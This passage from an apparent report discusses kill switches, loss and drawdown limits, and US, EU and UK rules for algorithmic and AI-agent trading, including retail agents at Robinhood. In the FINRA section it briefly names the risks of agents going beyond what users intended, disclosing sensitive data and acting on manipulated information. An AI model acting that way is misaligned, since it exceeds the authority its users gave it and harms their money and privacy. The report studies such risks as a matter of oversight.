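Language-model trading agents make this control harder to design, because a new prompt, a new memory or a provider's update to the model can also change the strategy. A firm can store a fingerprint of the approved model version, prompt and settings, and refuse orders from any other combination. Memory changes too often for this check, so the firm needs to log it and limit what it can affect.

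Reviews after an incident should cover other systems that could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million when a desk traded on leftover test data. It corrected that system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

### A staged plan for one fund

The imaginary fund can combine these controls in three stages. Reaching any one trigger in a column starts that stage.

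| | Stage 1: no purchases | Stage 2: halve the position | Stage 3: halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in one day | $4 million (2%) | $6 million (3%) | $10 million (5%) |
| Drawdown | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| The fund's own volatility over 20 days (target 10%) | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Data or system fault | Two price feeds differ by 0.2% for ten seconds | None | Both feeds fail, or the fund's record of its position differs from the broker's |
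| Who may restart | The manager on duty | The heads of trading and risk together | The head of risk and a senior manager who did not build the system |

The volatility trigger uses the fund's own returns because the system already cuts its position when the market becomes more volatile. A trigger based on market volatility would cut it a second time for the same reason. If the fund's volatility reaches 15%, the formula is not cutting the position fast enough. A 20-day estimate has a typical error of about 16% of the true volatility, so a reading of 15% is roughly three typical errors above the target and is unlikely to be chance.

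Data faults never trigger stage 2, because a system should not sell half its recorded holdings when its price or position data may be wrong.

Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the fund holds $126 million of futures. Stage 1 begins when the market is down 3.2% and stage 2 when it is down 4.8%. The market would have to fall 7.9% to reach the stage 3 loss limit, but the exchange pauses trading at 7%, when the fund has lost $8.8 million. The fund can't sell during a pause, so it has to make its main reduction earlier.

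After a 5% fall, the volatility formula alone would reduce the position to about $81 million. Stage 2 caps it at half the original position, or $63 million, so the fund sells another $18 million. This extra sale costs the fund $0.9 million if the market recovers by 5% the next day, and saves it the same amount if the market falls another 5%.

After stage 2, the fund could restore a quarter of the missing position each day. After a halt, it could restart with all order limits at a tenth of their normal size. It would have to measure drawdown from the restart, or the system would halt again immediately. But the fund would lose 36% of its capital in two consecutive 20% drawdowns, so it should refer a second halt to its owners.

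### How tight limits stop a sound system

A fund with a volatility of 10% a year has a daily standard deviation of 0.63%, or about $1.3 million. If returns were normally distributed and the fund halved its position after every daily loss of $2 million, it would make about 14 such cuts a year even if nothing were wrong. If the fund is expected to earn 5% a year above cash and each cut lasted three days, it would miss about $0.8 million of expected profit a year and pay $0.3 million in trading costs. Under the same assumption about returns, it would reach the $4 million limit only about once in five years. Real markets have more extreme days, so it would probably reach that limit more often.

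Drawdown limits can be misleading in a similar way. For a fund whose average return above cash is m and whose volatility is s, both per year, a standard result for random walks gives:

average time until a drawdown of D = (s² ÷ 2m²) × (exp(2mD ÷ s²) − 1) − D ÷ m

With a volatility of 10%, the formula gives these averages (the middle column uses its limit as m approaches zero, D² ÷ s²):

| Drawdown that stops the system | Sound system (+5% a year) | No advantage (0%) | Losing system (−5% a year) |
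|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 10% | 1.4 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| 15% | 4.0 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 8.8 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |

A 5% limit stops the sound system almost as soon as the losing one, so reaching it is weak evidence that anything is broken. The 20% limit distinguishes them much better, but the owners lose $40 million before it triggers. Drawdown limits are therefore mainly useful for capping losses.

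Limits on faults can be much tighter. A sound system should never send the same order twice or have position records that don't match its broker's, so the fund can stop it at the first confirmed case without many false alarms.

### What the law requires

The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the *market access rule*, which the SEC adopted in 2010. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), brokers with direct access to an exchange must block an order before it enters the market if it exceeds a preset credit or capital limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) adds that only authorised people may have access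 to the trading technology.

The rule covers orders from both people and programs, so it still applies when an AI agent makes the decision. It lets the broker use reasonable judgment to set each limit. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the accident had cost it.

This rule does not apply to the imaginary fund, because the fund is not a broker and it trades futures, which the rule does not cover. The brokers that clear the fund's futures trades have to screen its orders under rules set by the CFTC, the US futures regulator.

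The SEC shows little sign of planning to change Rule 15c3-5. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) describes a renewal of the rule's paperwork requirements with no new costs or deadlines. The main proposals that Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* highlights from the SEC's spring 2026 agenda concern record-keeping, custody and shareholder voting.

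The EU's standards for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, have applied since 2018 and are more specific. They require investment firms to:

- have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unfilled orders
- limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages
- produce real-time alerts within five seconds of the event
- disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person turns it back on
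- test their systems each year with twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months

Britain kept its own version of these standards after it left the EU. Its regulators also have general rules that require effective controls against mistaken orders, under which they fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

UK law also makes individuals accountable. Each senior manager at a bank or investment firm has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in the area they are responsible for. Firms must also certify that the people who approve or monitor trading algorithms are fit for the job. In July 2025 the government proposed moving the certification rules out of legislation and letting regulators simplify them, so firms should check the current rules. Senior managers therefore have a personal reason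 to ask whether London has the same hard block as New York.

The human involvement that EU law requires in trading comes from RTS 6, and the EU's AI Act adds little to it. The Act's human oversight duty applies to systems it classes as high-risk, which in finance are those that judge individuals' creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Trading agents are not among them, so the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone the high-risk duties does not affect trading desks.

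### Retail investors' agents

Private investors can now connect AI agents to their own brokerage accounts. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that the US broker Robinhood began to allow this for shares on 27 May 2026, then added options, and was due to add cryptocurrencies next. Public, another broker, started in March, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced a similar tool in June.

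Robinhood keeps the agent's money in a dedicated account, notifies the customer of every trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent at any time. The dedicated account is the strongest of these protections because it limits the possible loss to what the customer put in, provided that the agent can't borrow or take money from elsewhere. Notifications let the customer supervise the agent, but they help only if the customer is awake and understands the trade. Disconnecting the agent works like a kill switch, but the customer still has to decide what to do with the shares it bought.

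The company treats the agents as third-party tools that it does not control, supervise or audit, and its terms make customers responsible for their trades. On 23 June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC 13 questions about this arrangement. They asked which safeguards the SEC requires, whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an agent, and when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked about herding and about agents acting on false or manipulated information.

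The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. In *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, the blog elmerdata.ai (2026) reported that it could find no public reply by 13 August.

Under the market access rule, any order an agent sends to an exchange must pass the limits of the broker that connects to that exchange. But those limits are meant to protect brokers and markets from huge or mistaken orders, so they wouldn't stop an agent that slowly loses a customer's $5,000 through hundreds of small, valid trades.

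FINRA applies its existing rules to AI and has not written special ones for agents. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that in the 2026 report, FINRA discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time and described its rules as technology-neutral. Deschamps Marquis's *FINRA’s 2026 report addresses emerging trends and current practices* lists risks including agents that go beyond what the user intended and agents that disclose sensitive data. FINRA encourages firms to develop supervision specifically for agents.

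In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA asks firms to report how they use agents, including ones that execute trades, to inform its future guidance. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* describes good logs and limits on an agent's authority as emerging expectations, with no formal rule changes so far.

### Are new rules necessary?

The past cases support the view that existing rules are enough. Knight and Citigroup broke rules that already required the controls they lacked, and an AI law would not have connected Knight's $2 million limit to its order router. General rules also avoid arguments about what counts as AI, so a firm cannot escape them by calling its system something else.

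The Bank of England made a similar case in April. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) defended the Bank's technology-neutral approach as flexible and said firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. Breeden also cited a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to adopting AI safely. Their answers are weak evidence that the rules protect the public, because they show only that the rules did not hinder firms.

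Three months later, Breeden was more doubtful about the existing frameworks. In the June speech that questioned human approval of every action, she suggested that the Bank's simulations of herding, in which Germany's Bundesbank also takes part, could explore market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. She raised these controls as a subject for research and did not propose adopting them.

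New rules are most justified where existing controls leave a gap. One gap is responsibility for retail agents, since the broker disclaims it, the developer may not be registered and the customer can't inspect the model. The SEC could close much of this gap by stating which duties stay with the broker. SEC Chairman Atkins (2026) acknowledged a related difficulty in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*. Speaking about blockchain-based markets, he observed that software does not always fit the law's separate categories of broker, exchange and clearing agency.

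Firm-level limits also can't prevent a crash caused by many firms selling at once. If 200 funds each sell $100 million in the same hour, every fund may be within its limits, but the market has to absorb $20 billion in sales, a total that only an exchange or a regulator can see.

Existing circuit breakers respond to such a fall, whatever caused it. A special stop for AI would help only if it acted earlier or on fewer traders, which would require the exchange to know which orders came from the faulty models. EU rules require firms' records to identify the algorithm behind an order, but not which language model it uses. Even if orders were labelled accurately, stopping every agent would also remove those that were buying or providing liquidity. Blocking only the agents' sales would let them keep buying, but it would also stop funds from selling when they needed to reduce their risk and encourage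 others to sell before the stop began.
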